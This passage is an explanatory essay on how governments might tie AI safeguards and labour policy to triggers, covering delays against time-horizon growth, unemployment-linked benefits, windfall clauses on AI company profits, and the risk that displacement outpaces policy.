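Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can be used to defend almost any precaution, because a large enough catastrophe outweighs every other cost. They add that the costs of caution are easy to underestimate. Rules can favour large companies over start-ups or hinder the use of AI for defence. In the example, though, even a tenfold increase in the cost of delay would raise the required probability only to about 1 per cent. Whether the delay would prevent the harm may matter more. If it worked only half the time, the required probability would roughly double, and if it didn't work at all, no probability would justify it.

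### What a nine-month delay means

Suppose a government decides to install a safeguard once some economic statistic passes a threshold. The statistic appears three months late and the safeguard takes six months to install, so nine months pass before anyone is protected. AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, during the delay they would grow by a factor of

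$$2^{9/4} \approx 4.8.$$

A model that could do eight-hour tasks at the start would have successors that could do 38-hour tasks by the time the safeguard was ready.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues, that officials decide immediately, and that nobody starts work on the safeguard before the figure appears. Its least realistic assumption is that the statistic passes its threshold as soon as AI has the relevant ability. If firms took a year to adopt the AI before the figure moved, the delay would be 21 months and time horizons would grow about 38-fold. A time horizon 4.8 times longer doesn't make a model 4.8 times as dangerous, because the time horizons mostly concern software and a particular attack may need other skills.

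The table compares ways of shortening the original nine months.

| How people learn that AI has passed the threshold | Time to install the safeguard | Growth if time horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic, after 3 months | 6 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Company test, after 2 weeks | 6 months | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Statistic, after 3 months | 2 weeks, because it is already built | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
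| Company test, after 2 weeks | 2 weeks, because it is already built | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

In this example, building the safeguard in advance helps more than replacing the statistic with a faster test. That would change if slow adoption delayed the statistic by a year, because a test could then detect the ability long before the statistic moved.

Officials could instead compensate for the delay by setting the trigger lower. If an attack required models to do 40-hour tasks, a trigger with a nine-month delay would have to go off when they could do tasks of about eight hours. But nobody knows what unemployment or output would look like at that point, so officials would not know where to set the trigger.

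### Different triggers for security and labour policy

In their April 2026 RAND report, which language models largely drafted and the authors checked, Sarma and colleagues match security measures to models' capabilities and labour policy to observed economic effects. Security measures therefore require governments to have access to a model, and people able to test it, before the developer releases it. Governments can adjust labour policy as job losses, wages and productivity change.

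The researchers think public investment in research, computing and training should not depend on a trigger. Such projects take years, and stopping and restarting them whenever forecasts changed would be expensive.

This division follows from the criteria above but has not been tested. The report cites some indirect evidence from policy exercises in 2024, where participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that officials carrying out a policy triggered by "AGI" would interpret it in different ways.

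Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress, including AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger measures labour but is relevant to security. By Anthropic's index, Claude already "leads" about a quarter of the company's research, though leading a task may differ from substantially automating it.

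They don't want either trigger to set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances, so officials should use the indicators to reassess their plans.

The same history could support automatic triggers, because officials who decide case by case can choose to do nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to require officials to publish a decision within, say, 30 days of the trigger. They could still conclude that it was a false alarm, but they would have to explain why.

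### Support tied to unemployment

Governments already use automatic economic triggers for unemployment benefits. The Extended Benefits programme in the United States pays unemployed people for extra weeks when unemployment in their state is high. In some states, the trigger is met when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least 6.5 per cent and at least 1.1 times the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years.

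Unemployment is a good trigger for this decision because it is directly relevant to the harm. People who have lost their jobs need money whatever the cause, so officials don't have to prove that AI is responsible. No AI company can easily manipulate the figure, and the government can stop the extra payments after a false alarm.

The programme might still miss much of the harm that AI causes. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, and about 4 million more people would have to become unemployed for it to reach 6.5 per cent. People looking for their first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because they have no earnings record. This gap is serious if AI mainly reduces the hiring of young workers, as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests it may.

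The second condition makes sense for recessions, which end, but would work badly if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4 to 8 per cent and stays there. After two years, the rate is no longer higher than it was in either of the previous two years, so the extra payments stop although just as many people are out of work.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare broader support, including better unemployment insurance, more places on retraining programmes, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. The economic trigger would determine when to expand this support, but governments would have to build the support beforehand, because passing the laws and setting up the administration takes years.

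AI companies have offered money too. Nolan reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed 25 billion dollars in October 2025 to health and to helping society cope with AI's disruptions, possibly including widespread job losses. In March 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that the Foundation had pledged 1 billion dollars to mitigate job losses from AI. That pledge would come to 250 dollars each if shared among 4 million newly unemployed people. The money could pay for research and trial programmes, but governments would still have to provide most of the support.

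### Sharing very large profits

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses profit as its trigger. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, measured as a share of gross world product. The company would pay nothing below that level, so the promise should be cheap to make now.

Suppose a company promises to pay 20 per cent of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of GWP (about 1.15 trillion dollars). If it made a profit of 2 trillion dollars in a year, it would pay 170 billion.

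Profit works as a trigger for sharing income because the problem is that a few companies may end up with much of the world's income. The trigger also needs little lead time, since the money to be shared doesn't exist until the company has earned it. False alarms matter little, because a company that pays by mistake is still extremely profitable.

But profit is easy to manipulate. If the company in the example spent another 850 billion dollars on research and counted it as a cost, it would owe nothing. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of GWP would also owe nothing, although together they would earn 9 per cent. A better contract could count related companies together and limit deductions, but it couldn't remove every way of hiding profit.

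OpenAI's 2019 cap on investors' returns worked somewhat like a windfall clause, since everything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary stock for all shareholders. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of about 17 per cent a year. The Foundation already owns shares, so it also benefits from smaller gains. But AI might displace many workers long before the 15 years end.

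All such promises are hard to enforce. A company rich enough to owe a windfall might hire the best lawyers, influence the government, or persuade its partners to change the terms, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause. The promise would be stronger if the intended recipients could sue for the money and the company couldn't change the terms without their consent.

### If the economic change comes too fast

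Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI might displace workers too suddenly for their approach to labour policy to work. Suppose AI has displaced 2 per cent of workers when a trigger goes off, and that share doubles every six months. If the government has a payment system ready and can respond in four months, about 3 per cent of workers will have lost their jobs by the time help arrives. If it needs two years to pass a law and set up the system, 32 per cent will have lost them.

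An economic trigger can work even during rapid displacement if the system it activates already exists. Tracking indicators that change before unemployment does, such as wages and the hiring of young workers, would also help. These indicators are noisier and would produce more false alarms, but a false alarm matters less if the first response is small, such as extending benefits for people in one occupation.

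Retraining also assumes that there are other jobs to train for. Sarma and colleagues warn that comparable jobs might not appear in time if AI automated a broad range of office work. Even a perfectly timed retraining programme would then fail, and people would need income from some other source.

People may also lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. Once AI can do a group of workers' jobs cheaply, their employer can threaten to replace them, and a strike becomes much less effective. Their bargaining power then depends on what AI can do, even while employment is still high. If gradual disempowerment follows, then by the time unemployment rises, voters might no longer be able to get a generous law passed.

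This is a good reason to pass the law early and leave only the payments to an economic trigger. But a government that no longer depended on workers could repeal the law before making any payments. A public fund that already held shares in AI companies would need no trigger. If AI turned out to be less important than expected, the public would own shares worth less than hoped. A government could still seize the fund or take money from it, but taking property that millions of people already have is usually harder than cancelling a promise.
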